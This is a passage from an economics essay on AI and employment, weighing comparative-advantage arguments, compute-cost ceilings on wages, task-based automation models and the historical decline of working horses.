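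Smith argues that this won't happen because more AI makes society richer, and a richer society will pay more for whatever AI does best. The opportunity cost of using AI for lesser tasks therefore keeps rising, and he writes that no amount of physical abundance can make comparative advantage irrelevant. He is right that the opportunity cost can't reach zero while compute has any other valuable use. But whether it stays high enough to support a good wage depends on whether valuable uses for compute grow faster than compute does, which the theorem doesn't determine.

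Smith acknowledges that the argument has limits, because only AI needs compute but people and AI both need energy. If companies could make more compute simply by using more energy, their bids might push energy and food beyond what people could afford. He doubts that more energy would be enough, citing Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Because energy prices have changed little over time, he infers that the bottlenecks are in chipmaking. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called the good outcome possible, not certain, and supported some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres use.

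### The replies

In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from March 2024, Steve Newman asked Smith why a hypothetical planner who cares only about material wealth would spend anything on feeding and housing people when the same resources could build more chip factories. Farmland could hold solar panels, and a farm robot could clear ground for a factory. The planner might want people to do some of the work at any one moment, but Newman argued that over the years the larger opportunity cost of supporting them would be the compute that never got built.

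Smith replied that comparative advantage does need a limit specific to one producer. He said he couldn't answer the technological question of whether investment would overcome the limit on compute. The two agreed that people would have plenty of work if a natural limit prevented the efficient conversion of resources into ever more AI, and that a legal cap on data centres' energy would have the same effect. They also agreed that governments could instead share out the wealth, for instance by nationalising natural resources. Without any of these, a potentially large part of the population would become poor, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills across the board. Newman expected no serious natural limit.

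Ten months later, Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, objected to the inference from trade to wages. He argues that comparative advantage shows people gain from specialising and trading, but is compatible with any wage, including one below subsistence level (the least a person can live on). He agrees that people could find some kind of job after AGI by accepting a low enough wage, but questions whether it would pay enough to live on.

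The theorem guarantees the person in the example at least as much as they could make alone, which was four designs and 32 letters a day. This helps explain Barnett's point, because few people today could feed themselves by working alone. A whole population would be much better protected, since its members could ignore AI and go on trading with one another as they do now, but only while they still had the land and energy to do it. Comparative advantage also applies to the poorest workers alive today, many of whom can't afford enough food. The LessWrong post *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes a similar point about a milder outcome, in which people keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks but earn a fraction of current wages.

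Barnett also stresses that the number of AI workers could grow quickly because they would be software, which companies could add as fast as they could make hardware. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125, based mainly on a growth model in which land and energy eventually run short. These are his personal guesses, and they concern only wages. People could still live well on dividends, government payments or charity.

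How much work existing hardware could do is uncertain. According to the blog post *Compute as People*, the world had the equivalent of about 4 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, at the end of 2024. If each could do two hours of expert work per hour on tasks that AI could already handle, together they would have matched 8 million people, compared with about a billion knowledge workers worldwide. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million leading-model agents at once. If an hour of an agent's work equalled an hour of a person's, agents running 168 hours a week would supply as many hours as 140 to 720 million people working 40-hour weeks. The comparison is crude, since many agents still need help or fail, but it suggests that the limit Smith relies on is real today and could loosen considerably within a few years.

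### The most an employer will pay

Smith's prediction and Barnett's both follow from one calculation. Suppose an employer can get an hour's worth of a person's work from a machine, to the same standard. Unless customers prefer a human or the law requires one, the employer won't pay the person more than the machine costs. Let $p$ be the rent for an hour of the AI system and $h$ the number of hours it needs to do what the person does in one hour. The wage $w$ then has a ceiling:

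$$w \le p\,h.$$

In the example, the person writes eight letters an hour, which take the AI 12 minutes, so $h = 0.2$.

Suppose that designs sell for 12.50 dollars each. The AI produces 20 of them an hour, so an hour of its time rents for 250 dollars. It needs 12 minutes to do an hour of the letter-writer's work. Those 12 minutes cost 50 dollars, so an employer will pay a person up to 50 dollars an hour, or up to 100,000 dollars over a 2,000-hour year. This is the world Smith describes, in which compute has such valuable uses that hiring people for the rest of the work saves money.

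Suppose companies build so many AI systems that the price of a design drops to 75 cents and an hour of AI time rents for 15 dollars. The same 12 minutes of AI time then cost 3 dollars, so the person can earn at most 6,000 dollars a year.

The person has the same comparative advantage in both cases, and only the value of compute has changed. The AI still gives up half a design for each letter it writes, and an hour of the person's letter-writing can still be traded for up to four designs.

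Three dollars might buy more in that world than it does now, because many other goods would be cheaper too, but AI might not make everything cheaper. Suppose the letter-writer spends 20 of every 50 dollars earned on rent and food, and 30 on things that AI can make. If those things become 94 percent cheaper, like the letter-writer's own work, they will cost 1.80 dollars. If scarce land keeps rent and food at their old prices, the same purchases will cost 21.80 dollars in total, and an hour's pay of 3 dollars will cover about a seventh of that. If rent and food also became 94 percent cheaper, the letter-writer would live as well as before. So how far AI could lower living standards depends heavily on the goods that it can't make cheaper.

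The formula also has to allow for human review, since someone often has to check and correct what the AI does. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) models a firm that gives a task to AI when the compute plus the time people spend reviewing the result costs no more than a person doing the task. If review takes a fraction $v$ of an hour for each hour of work replaced, and reviewers earn the same wage, the employer compares $w$ with $ph + wv$. The ceiling becomes

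$$w \le \frac{p\,h}{1-v}.$$

| Review per hour of work replaced | Ceiling with compute at 50 dollars | Ceiling with compute at 3 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 dollars | 3 dollars |
| 15 minutes | 67 dollars | 4 dollars |
| 30 minutes | 100 dollars | 6 dollars |
| 54 minutes | 500 dollars | 30 dollars |

Human review of AI output protects wages well only when it takes nearly as long as the work itself. If an hour-long task needs 30 minutes of review, the wage ceiling is twice what it would be without review, but a firm that hands all its tasks to AI needs only half as many hours of human work for the same output.

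Employment costs beyond the wage work in the opposite direction. If recruiting, supervising and insuring a worker costs 4 dollars an hour, and a machine that does the same work costs 3, no employer who can use the machine will hire that worker at any positive wage.

A low wage ceiling in one occupation needn't lower wages elsewhere. If machines could write letters for 3 dollars an hour but couldn't nurse patients at any price, they would set no ceiling on nurses' pay, and letter-writers could retrain as nurses. Past automation worked roughly this way, setting a low ceiling on pay for some tasks and none for others. The danger to wages is a low ceiling on every task at once. Restrepo derives the ceiling for an economy in which AGI can do all the work.

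### Where the ceiling is today

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge* (2026) reports that in mid-October an H100 rented for 2.74 dollars an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was 3.53 dollars. If half an hour on one chip replaces an hour of expert work, as *Compute as People* estimates, the transaction price implies a wage ceiling of about 1.40 dollars an hour for tasks that AI can already do well, which is lower than in the 3-dollar case.

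Experts still earn far more than that, because their jobs also include tasks that AI does badly or that need close supervision. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR, an AI evaluation organisation, tested six AI models on a harder research task, improving a record in a competition to make a program run faster. Skilled people needed about 16 hours for each one-percent improvement, which cost about 2,500 dollars at 150 dollars an hour. METR then estimated how much a user could spend on each model before a person became cheaper. These estimates ranged from nothing to 3,300 dollars, so a person was cheaper than at least one model from the start. METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and developers have since released stronger models.

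Trends in compute prices give each side some support. Smith's scarcity is visible in the market for chips. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen 40 percent as demand for AI surged, and in November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described demand for AI chips as still outstripping supply. But the cost of replacing a worker also depends on how many chip-hours the work takes, and software improvements reduce that number. Epoch AI calculates that since 2023 the price of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games of skill, has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that pace, a ceiling of 50 dollars would fall to 3 dollars in about 13 months. Benchmarks are much simpler than jobs, so the ceiling on whole jobs has probably fallen more slowly. Still, for the ceiling to hold steady on any task that AI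 can do, compute rents have to rise as fast as the compute needed for the task falls, and a 40 percent rise is far too small.

An Econlib article from May 2026, which restates the optimistic case, argues that this decline may soon slow. It cites a 280-fold fall between 2022 and 2024 in the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, and calculates that only about a 140-fold gain in chip density remains before transistors reach the width of an atom. This is weak evidence of a floor, because chips didn't become 280 times denser in those two years, so most of the saving must have come from elsewhere, including better software. The article's other point, that cheaper AI leads people to find new uses for it and so keeps compute scarce, is stronger and close to Smith's. Its writer also accepts that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains.

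### Some work, but at what wage?

The churn argument rests on an unstated premise that job creation for people doesn't depend on which tasks machines can do. Comparative advantage supports a weak version of this premise. Even if machines were better at every task, some work would still be worth giving to people, provided that compute had other valuable uses and that hiring people didn't cost more than it saved.

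Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the new jobs will pay enough to live on, or as much as the old ones did, which matters most to workers. That depends on the price of compute, how much of it each task takes, and what happens to the cost of food and housing. These can't be inferred from the theorem or from the history of job creation. Gross job flows don't measure pay, so they wouldn't reveal a fall in the ceiling that compute costs place on wages. Where the legal minimum wage is above that ceiling, the fall would show up as lost jobs, or as jobs that employers never created.

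## Where new jobs come from in task-based models

Ricardo's theory assumes a fixed list of goods. Advocates of the churn argument expect the list to grow, because many of the jobs they count on to replace lost ones involve work that nobody did before. Economists who study automation represent this with task-based models, in which technology can automate existing tasks and create new ones. Most of this work now starts from the model in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race Between Machine and Man* (2016, revised version published in 2018).

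### Who does which task

The tasks that go into an economy's output can be arranged on a line by comparative advantage, so that a person's output per hour relative to a machine's rises from left to right. The line runs from $N-1$ to $N$, so its length is always one. When someone invents a new task, it joins at the right end, and an obsolete task drops out at the left.

Machines can do only the tasks up to some point $I$, which marks how far automation technology has got. Up to that point employers can choose, and they choose whichever is cheaper. Let $W$ be the hourly wage, $R$ the hourly rent of a machine, and $\gamma_L(z)$ and $\gamma_K(z)$ the amounts of task $z$ that a person and a machine get through in an hour. Employers use the machine when

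$$z \le I \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{R}{\gamma_K(z)} < \frac{W}{\gamma_L(z)}.$$

The second condition applies the wage ceiling to one task at a time. If a machine that can do all three tasks below rents for 10 dollars an hour, a person paid 30 dollars an hour keeps a task only by doing more than three times as much of it per hour as the machine does.

| Task | Person's hourly output relative to the machine's | Cheaper at a wage of 30 dollars | Cheaper at a wage of 15 dollars |
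|---|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices | 0.5 | Machine | Machine |
| Drafting contracts | 2 | Machine | Person |
| Negotiating with suppliers | 5 | Person | Person |

A fall in wages can therefore bring a task back to people.

The labour share depends on how the line divides. Let $\Gamma$ stand for the part of production that people do. In the simplest case, where people are equally good at all their tasks and machines at all theirs, it is the length of the line to the right of the automation point, $N - I$. Let $A_L$ and $A_K$ be the productivity that people and machines have in common across tasks, and let $\sigma$ be the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The labour share is then

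$$s_L = \left[\,1 + \frac{1-\Gamma}{\Gamma}\left(\frac{R/A_K}{W/A_L}\right)^{1-\sigma}\right]^{-1}.$$

If $\Gamma$ is 0.6 and a unit of work costs the same from either source, the labour share is 60 percent. Suppose machines then become half as expensive, with $\sigma$ at 0.8. If people keep the same tasks, the labour share rises slightly, to 63 percent, because tasks are hard to swap for one another and spending shifts towards the ones that are still expensive. If machines also take over a tenth of all tasks, so that $\Gamma$ falls to 0.5, the labour share drops to 53 percent. Cheaper machines therefore affect workers quite differently from machines that take over more tasks, and only the latter move the dividing point.

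### Three effects on the demand for labour

Total pay is output multiplied by the labour share, and new technology can change both.

When machines take over tasks, $I$ moves right, $\Gamma$ shrinks and people receive a smaller share of the economy's income. This is the displacement effect. Automation also makes output cheaper, and the savings raise demand for everything, including the tasks people still do. ITIF's example of cheaper legal services illustrates this productivity effect.

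The two effects need not be similar in size. At a wage of 30 dollars an hour, a contract that takes a person half an hour costs 15 dollars. A machine that needs a full hour and rents for 10 dollars an hour saves the employer 5 dollars. If the machine rented for 14.50 dollars, the employer would still switch and the person would lose just as much work, but the saving would be only 50 cents. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies like the second machine "so-so". Provided that other tasks remain for people to do, workers are better off when the machine that replaces them saves a lot than when it saves little. If automation cuts the labour share from 60 to 54 percent, output has to rise by about 11 percent to restore total pay to its earlier level.

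New tasks work in the other direction. When inventors add a task at the right-hand end of the line, $N$ rises, $\Gamma$ grows and people receive a larger share of output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. It restores the labour share, whereas the productivity effect alone can raise pay while the share stays low.

### What happened before and after 1987

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used the model to estimate the effects in US data since 1947. They inferred changes in $\Gamma$ from the labour-share equation because national accounts don't record tasks. For each industry, they calculated how far the labour share should have moved because of the prices of labour and capital alone, and attributed the rest of its movement to a change in $\Gamma$. They counted a fall in $\Gamma$ over a five-year window as displacement and a rise as reinstatement.

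Their results, as percentages of labour demand (measured by total pay per head of population), are these.

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement, per year | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement, per year | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Net change, per year | −0.01 | −0.35 |
| Reinstatement as a share of displacement | 98 percent | 50 percent |

For four decades after the Second World War, new tasks offset almost all of the labour demand lost to automation. Over the next three decades they offset half, leaving a net loss of 0.35 percent a year, or about a tenth of labour demand over the thirty years. Productivity growth also slowed, from about 2.4 percent a year to about 1.5, so there was a smaller productivity effect to offset the remaining loss. Displacement accelerated most sharply in manufacturing.

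US employers added tens of millions of jobs, net, between 1987 and 2017. The job growth that advocates of the churn argument cite continued even though reinstatement had fallen to half of displacement. Productivity growth and a larger population kept employment rising, but weak reinstatement held down pay and the labour share.

The method has two weaknesses. If an industry automated some tasks and added others in the same five years, the method captures only the difference, so it probably understates both effects. The labour share can also fall for reasons other than automation, such as rising profits at firms with few competitors. Acemoglu and Restrepo partly address this by comparing their estimates with direct indicators. Estimated displacement was larger in industries that adopted more industrial robots, for example, and estimated reinstatement was larger in those with more new job titles.

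Later studies using other methods mostly point in the same direction. In 2022 the same two economists attributed 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980 to falling relative pay for groups whose routine tasks had been automated. The patent evidence from Autor and colleagues also fits a stronger displacement effect after 1980. These estimates all end before ChatGPT appeared, so none of them measures how generative AI affects displacement or the creation of new tasks.

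### The assumption inside the reinstatement effect

Acemoglu and Restrepo define the new tasks that produce reinstatement as ones "in which labor has a comparative advantage". Their model always adds new tasks at the end of the range where people's comparative advantage is greatest. Reinstatement therefore seems to supply the mechanism missing from the churn argument only because the model assumes that people will do the new tasks.

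Suppose instead that a retailer begins writing a personal product description for every visitor to its website, which nobody did before, and uses software to do it from the first day. This is new work in the everyday sense, but it isn't reinstatement. It would lower the labour share in the industry data, and the method would count it as displacement even though no worker lost a task.

This definition is reasonable for Acemoglu and Restrepo's purpose, which was to explain how the labour share could stay roughly stable through a century of mechanisation. But the model is problematic as a reason to expect jobs after AI, because the churn argument requires job creation for people to be independent of which tasks machines can do, whereas the reinstatement effect depends on this. The model supports the conditional claim that people will do well if enough tasks keep appearing in which they have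 the advantage.

An illustration with invented numbers separates the arrival of new tasks from the question of who does them. People start with 100 tasks. Machines take over six of these a year, and six new ones appear. Let $h$, which here is a share and not a number of hours, be the fraction of the new tasks that go to people. After $t$ years people have

$$T = 100 - 6t + 6ht = 100 - 6(1-h)\,t.$$

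| Share of new tasks going to people ($h$) | Human tasks after five years | Human tasks after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3/4 | 92.5 | 85 |
| 1/2 | 85 | 70 |
| 0 | 70 | 40 |

Sixty new tasks appear over the decade in every row, so a count of new products, services or kinds of work would be the same for all four economies. At $h = 1/2$, keeping people at 100 tasks would require twelve new tasks a year, and at $h = 0$ no number would be enough.

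Jobs need not fall in proportion to the number of tasks people do, because people could spend longer on each task they keep. If those tasks are essential to the rest of the economy, demand for them may even rise a good deal. In principle, everyone could work on the 40 tasks in the last row, though the table can't be used to work out their wages.

How far new tasks offset displacement in the past depended on $h$, the number of new tasks, and the pace at which machines took over old ones. Faster displacement explains much of the fall in Acemoglu and Restrepo's ratio of reinstatement to displacement from 98 to 50 percent. Even if reinstatement had held at its earlier rate of 0.47 percent a year, the ratio would have dropped to 67 percent. The rest of the fall reflects weaker reinstatement, but the model can't show how much of that weakening came from machines taking new tasks, because their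 definition sets $h$ at one.

Setting $h$ near one was reasonable for most of the period because each machine did a narrow set of things. A power loom couldn't repair looms, and the software that replaced bookkeepers couldn't advise clients on an acquisition. Engineers needed years to build a machine for anything else, so new work went to people almost by default. That default is much weaker when a system can attempt an unfamiliar task from a written description. About 60 percent of US workers in 2018 had job titles that dated from after 1940, but they took up that new work in competition with the older, narrower kind of machine.

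### The force that pulls the balance back

Acemoglu and Restrepo offer a reason to expect new tasks for people to keep appearing. Firms develop technology for profit, either to automate an existing task or to create a new one that uses labour. Automation raises productivity more than wages, so labour becomes cheaper relative to what it produces. This makes further automation less profitable and new labour-using tasks more profitable.

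A firm might be choosing between two projects. The first would replace an hour of a person's time with a machine that costs 10 dollars. The second is a new service that needs an hour of a person's time and replaces something customers now buy for 25 dollars. At an hourly wage of 30 dollars, automation saves 20 dollars and the new service loses 5. If earlier automation has pushed the wage down to 15 dollars, automation saves only 5 and the new service earns 10, so the firm shifts its research budget toward the new service.

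This mechanism can keep the two kinds of innovation going at the same pace over the long run, so that the labour share settles at a steady level. If a burst of automation moves the economy off that path, the incentives bring it back. This is a better argument than historical precedent, because it explains why heavy displacement might lead to reinstatement.

It can also fail. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that if the long-run cost of renting machines is low enough relative to wages, the economy ends up automating every task. In the example, suppose the machine costs 1 dollar an hour instead of 10, and machines can also supply what customers used to buy for 25 dollars at a price of 2. The new service is then worth offering only if someone will work for less than 2 dollars an hour. Smith and Barnett disagreed about whether compute will become that cheap, and the answer also determines whether new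 tasks are worth inventing.

The force that creates new tasks works through lower wages relative to productivity, so workers lose out before they benefit. A minimum wage, or people's refusal to work below some rate, can stop it early. It also takes as long as the research behind the new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that if automation becomes permanently rather than temporarily easier, the economy settles on a new path with a lower labour share. In *The Race between man and machine*, a short research brief on the model, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) caution that there is no guarantee the force is powerful enough.

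The price comparison doesn't capture a further difficulty with AI. In the task-based model, automating a task takes an invention aimed at that task, so workers keep a new task until someone makes that invention. Firms weigh research on automation against research on new tasks because the two are separate projects. But a developer who improves a general-purpose AI model improves it for old and new tasks together, and has little reason to hold back when wages in one occupation fall.

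Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model one way people could lose tasks by doing them. Doing a task produces data, such as call transcripts or a law firm's past cases, that AI companies can train on, so labour, in their words, "trains its own replacement". The model has a fixed set of tasks, so no new ones replace those that people lose. If the data from each task helps only with that task, the economy may become fully automated or people may keep some tasks permanently, depending on how easily tasks substitute for one another and how quickly extra data stops helping. If the data also helps with similar tasks, and a chain of such similarities connects every task to every other, the economy always ends up fully automated.

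Unless investors also keep adding capital, the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time, a much slower decline than a fixed percentage a year. If the share fell in proportion to $1/t$, for example, going from 20 percent to 10 would take as long as it had taken to reach 20. People keep these last tasks because machines still do them so badly that the compute costs too much.

If machines also learned to do new tasks over time, people could end up with fewer tasks even if every new task went to them at first ($h = 1$). Suppose people got all six new tasks each year, but machines learned each one after five years and also took over six of the original tasks a year. After ten years, people would have 40 of the original tasks and the 30 newest ones. That total of 70 is the same as if half the new tasks had gone to machines immediately.

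### Are new jobs made of old pieces?

The reinstatement effect depends on whether machines can do new tasks as soon as they appear, which in turn depends on what those tasks consist of. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) assumes that all human work breaks down into "atomistic" tasks that never change and are far smaller than the tasks in official job descriptions. O*NET, the US database of occupations, lists teaching economic theory as one of an economist's main tasks. Korinek and Suh divide it into planning the course, recalling the theories, preparing slides, speaking, understanding students' questions, grading problem sets, reading students' facial expressions and more.

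On this view, innovation recombines existing basic pieces of work rather than adding new ones. One example is prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI systems, which looked like a new occupation after 2022. It consists of deciding what output you want, writing a prompt, entering it, reading and judging the result, deciding whether to try again, and passing the result on. People did all of these things long before generative AI.

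If Korinek and Suh are right, being new doesn't protect a job. Once machines can do the pieces of a job, they can also do new combinations of them, and $h$ falls towards zero for all new tasks at about the same time. Prompt engineering's declining novelty fits this, since an AI agent now goes through most of the same steps when it delegates work to another agent.

Korinek and Suh treat coordination as another elementary task, to be automated when machines have enough compute for it. In their example, keeping track of the plan is one of the things a teacher does. This is a reply to the objection that a machine might be able to do every step of a job and still not be able to do the job, because much of the skill may lie in choosing which step comes next and noticing when the plan has gone wrong.

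That answer saves the claim but makes it less informative. An economist can always take whatever a new job requires that machines lack and list it as an elementary task that machines haven't mastered yet. So we can't use the decomposition to predict when machines will be able to do new jobs, or whether they ever will. Korinek and Suh address that question separately by ranking tasks according to the compute a machine needs to do them. If there is a maximum amount of compute that any task needs, as the brain's finite capacity suggests, a growing supply of compute eventually exceeds it. If there is no maximum, some tasks always remain for people, and wages may rise indefinitely if enough tasks need a lot of compute.

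New job titles in the past are weak evidence that AI will create new work for people. Aircraft designers and mental-health counsellors found work after the war because their jobs involved work that the machines of the time couldn't do, not because their titles were new. Anyone forecasting reinstatement has to identify work that AI won't be able to do, or will do only at great expense. The leading candidate is managing AI itself.

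### Supervising, checking and integrating

In "AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs", a September 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith argues that AI is giving workers new tasks. He says software engineers write less and less code themselves but spend more time working out what to ask AI for, checking that it has produced what they wanted, and fitting the result into a product. Others work on improving AI or finding uses for it. Smith counts all of this as new work, and points out that software developers' share of US employment has been rising. He thinks people underestimate this because they don't know how they produce value at work. In his view, each job is part of a larger production process, so taking some tasks away from workers can make the rest of their contribution worth more.

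Broken into elementary steps, these tasks look like the ones Korinek and Suh list for prompt engineering. Reading, judging and deciding whether to try again are old functions. But that only shows AI could do them in principle. Smith is describing who does them now, and he is plainly right about software.

How much employment supervision can support depends on how long it takes. If an engineer who used to spend eight hours writing a program now spends two hours directing and checking a model, demand for software has to quadruple to keep total hours steady. It may do so, and the developer figures suggest that demand can grow a lot. If better models cut the two hours to one, demand has to reach eight times its original level. Supervision is an unusual source of new work because each improvement in the model reduces the need to supervise it.

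Smith argues that the need won't vanish. To replace jobs wholesale, he writes, AI would have to become much more agentic, meaning that it would act for longer without instructions, and this would make it less reliable from a human point of view. He therefore predicts that people will always have jobs keeping AI agents on track. The loss of reliability is plausible, since a system with more freedom has more ways to depart from what its user wanted. But for people to always have these jobs, they must also remain better or cheaper than other AI systems at spotting the departures, which again assumes that labour has a comparative advantage in the new task.

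A commenter on Smith's post gives two reasons to believe his view for now. Having agents review other agents multiplies the computing bill, and the reviewers may share the faults of the agents they review. The shared faults could persist, but the cost argument is weaker because the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling many times over each year. Smith acknowledges that nobody knows whether the present situation can last indefinitely, and he calls his view a bet.

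Smith also cites Census Bureau survey data, by way of the economist Alex Tabarrok. Among firms using AI, 44 percent said it supplemented or enhanced work an employee already did, 10 percent said it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11 percent said it introduced a task no one had been doing. Smith concludes that the new tasks probably match or slightly exceed the replaced ones.

The 11 percent is a share of firms, as he acknowledges, so a firm that replaced fifty tasks weighs the same as one that added a single task. The larger problem is that the answer doesn't show whether a person or AI does the new task. A hotel whose chatbot now answers guests' questions at three in the morning, when the desk used to be closed, has introduced a new task, and so has a bank that hires someone to audit its AI's lending decisions. In the illustration, the survey bears on how many new tasks appear,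 but the churn argument depends on $h$.

In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Census Bureau researchers Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from about 117,000 businesses, roughly a tenth of those the bureau approached. Most firms that had replaced tasks with AI had replaced only a small number, and just 2 percent of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. These findings agree with Smith's account of the present.

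*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds no significant link between job cuts and workers' use of AI for their own tasks, such as writing or searching for information, after controlling for how far the firm had built AI into its operations. But firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in adapting their operations to it, were more likely to report that employment had fallen. These are correlations, and firms already planning cuts may be the most eager to reorganise around AI. Still, the supervising and checking that Smith describes belongs mainly to the first kind of use, where a person prompts the system directly. By early 2026 only 18 percent of firms used AI in any business function, and more than half of those used it in three or fewer.

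## The comparison with working horses

People have often taken up new kinds of work after machines took over older ones, and supervising AI is the latest. Working horses also moved to new work for a time. Railways replaced them on long journeys in the nineteenth century, but farmers and hauliers found other uses for them, and the number of horses kept growing. Then petrol engines improved, and within about forty years American farmers had given up almost nine in ten of their horses and mules.

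### What the comparison is meant to show

The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses in an April 1983 newsletter, which the blog Conversable Economist (2016) quotes at length. He pointed out that farmers couldn't have saved their horses from the tractor by feeding them less oats. Farmers got rid of the horses, and this caused no political problem because "horses don't vote". Leontief expected computers to replace much human labour in the same way, and thought society would need a new way to distribute income.

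The remark about oats contains the economic argument. Workers who compete with a machine can often keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. Horses couldn't, because their pay was their food and shelter, and a horse given less would soon have been too weak to work. A pay cut can't save a job if a machine does the work for less than it costs to keep the worker fit to do it.

Leontief's forecast for people has failed so far. In 1982, with US unemployment around 10 percent, he described a chronic rise in unemployment from one business cycle to the next. That rise stopped, and unemployment was 5.5 percent or lower in several later periods. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who assumes that each new machine will replace people as the tractor replaced horses.

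In their 2015 *Foreign Affairs* article *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee used the comparison to answer the charge that people worried about technology's effect on jobs commit the lump-of-labour fallacy. They imagined a debate in the early 1900s in which someone pointed to the horse's resilience and accused pessimists of a "lump of equine labor fallacy", though the pessimists would soon have been proved right.

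Working horses are therefore a counterexample to the idea that past demand for labour guarantees future demand, because demand for their labour survived many waves of new technology and then collapsed. This doesn't show that demand for human labour will collapse too, or when it would. But the churn argument has an unstated premise that rests on the historical record, and the equivalent premise for horses held for decades before it failed.

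Some economists still answer fears about AI with comparative advantage alone. In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, Hendrickson (2026) objects that people who expect machines to do everything confuse absolute advantage with opportunity cost. The economist Brad DeLong had already parodied this kind of reassurance in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015), where he assured readers that most horses would still have useful tasks to perform.

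In March 2026 the journalist Annie Lowrey asked readers of *The Atlantic* whether they were coal or a horse. Better steam engines needed less coal for the same work, which made steam power cheaper and led to so many new uses that coal consumption grew. The same engines replaced horses. DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, answers that occupations that can use AI as a complement, such as software engineering, look more like coal in the short to medium run. Over longer periods, he thinks any given bundle of tasks could be replaced, as horses were.

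### Horse numbers before and after the engine

The farm census counts published by USDA, the US Department of Agriculture, go back to 1840.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 |
| 1860 | 7.4 |
| 1880 | 12.2 |
| 1900 | 21.5 |
| 1910 | 24.0 |
| 1920 | 25.2 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1959 | 2.9 |

Horse numbers grew fivefold between 1840 and 1900 (Brynjolfsson and McAfee say sixfold) as railways spread, slightly faster than the human population. Railways did take work from horses. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833, after the railway opened, only one did. But people and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and growing cities needed horses for cabs, omnibuses and deliveries.

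Railways don't explain most of the American increase, though. In New England, the number of farm horses and mules increased by only 44 percent in those sixty years. In the seven states from Minnesota and the Dakotas down to Missouri and Kansas, it increased 30-fold as settlers ploughed new land. So the figures show that the number of horses grew during the railway age, but not that railways were the main cause.

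A count of horse jobs in 1900 would have looked reassuring. The number of horses on farms had risen 23 percent in ten years. USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) gives the number off farms as 2.9 million in 1900 and 3.2 million in 1910. At the start of 1914, several years after Ford began selling the Model T, farm horses were more numerous than in 1910 and slightly more expensive. An observer could have noted that horse numbers had grown through the arrival of the steam engine, the telegraph and the railway, and concluded that the car would be no different.

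The decline began in the cities. The number of horses off farms fell from 3.2 million in 1910 to 1.7 million in 1920. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), an economic history of the tractor, uses annual estimates in which numbers on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. Farms had 246,000 tractors in 1920 and about 4.69 million in 1954. Southeast AgNet (2026) puts the number of horses and mules in 1954 at 4.1 million.

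According to *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South* in Small Farmer's Journal, most people in the years after the First World War couldn't imagine that working horses would lose their important place. By the late 1950s, the government economist Csorba, in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, was describing an "almost complete replacement".

Gross flows would have been as poor a guide for horses as they are for jobs. At the start of 1924, USDA counted about 1.5 million foals under a year old on farms. The number of farm horses and mules had fallen by 413,000 over the previous year, so farms must have lost about 1.9 million animals through death or sale. Breeders had replaced nearly four-fifths of those losses, and a count of births alone would have suggested a thriving industry.

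### Why a horse stopped being worth its keep

Horses took a lot of land and labor to keep. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. In 1915, US horses and mules needed 93 million acres, and for the previous few decades those on farms alone had consumed the output of about 22 percent of all harvested cropland. Horses also needed feeding and cleaning even when there was no work for them. Americans spent 792 million hours caring for farm horses in 1944, or roughly 65 hours per animal.

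A working horse's price depends on how far the value of its work exceeds its keep. Let $v$ be the value of a year's work, $u$ the yearly cost of upkeep, and $n$ the number of working years left. Ignoring interest, the most a farmer will pay is

$$P = n\,(v-u).$$

Suppose a horse does work worth 120 dollars a year, costs 100 dollars a year to keep and has ten working years left, so it is worth 200 dollars. If cheaper tractor services reduce the value of its work by 5 percent, to 114 dollars a year, its price falls by 30 percent, to 140 dollars. If the value of its work falls to 100 dollars a year, the horse is worth nothing as a worker, although it can still pull as much as before.

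After adjustment for inflation, the price of a mature horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925, according to Olmstead and Rhode. Without that adjustment, the average price of a farm horse fell from 105.85 dollars in 1910–1914 to 84.40 dollars in January 1939, according to The Twentieth Century's *1938* (2013), a reposted yearbook entry. Its companion, The Twentieth Century's *1940* (2013), gives 69.10 dollars for December 1940.

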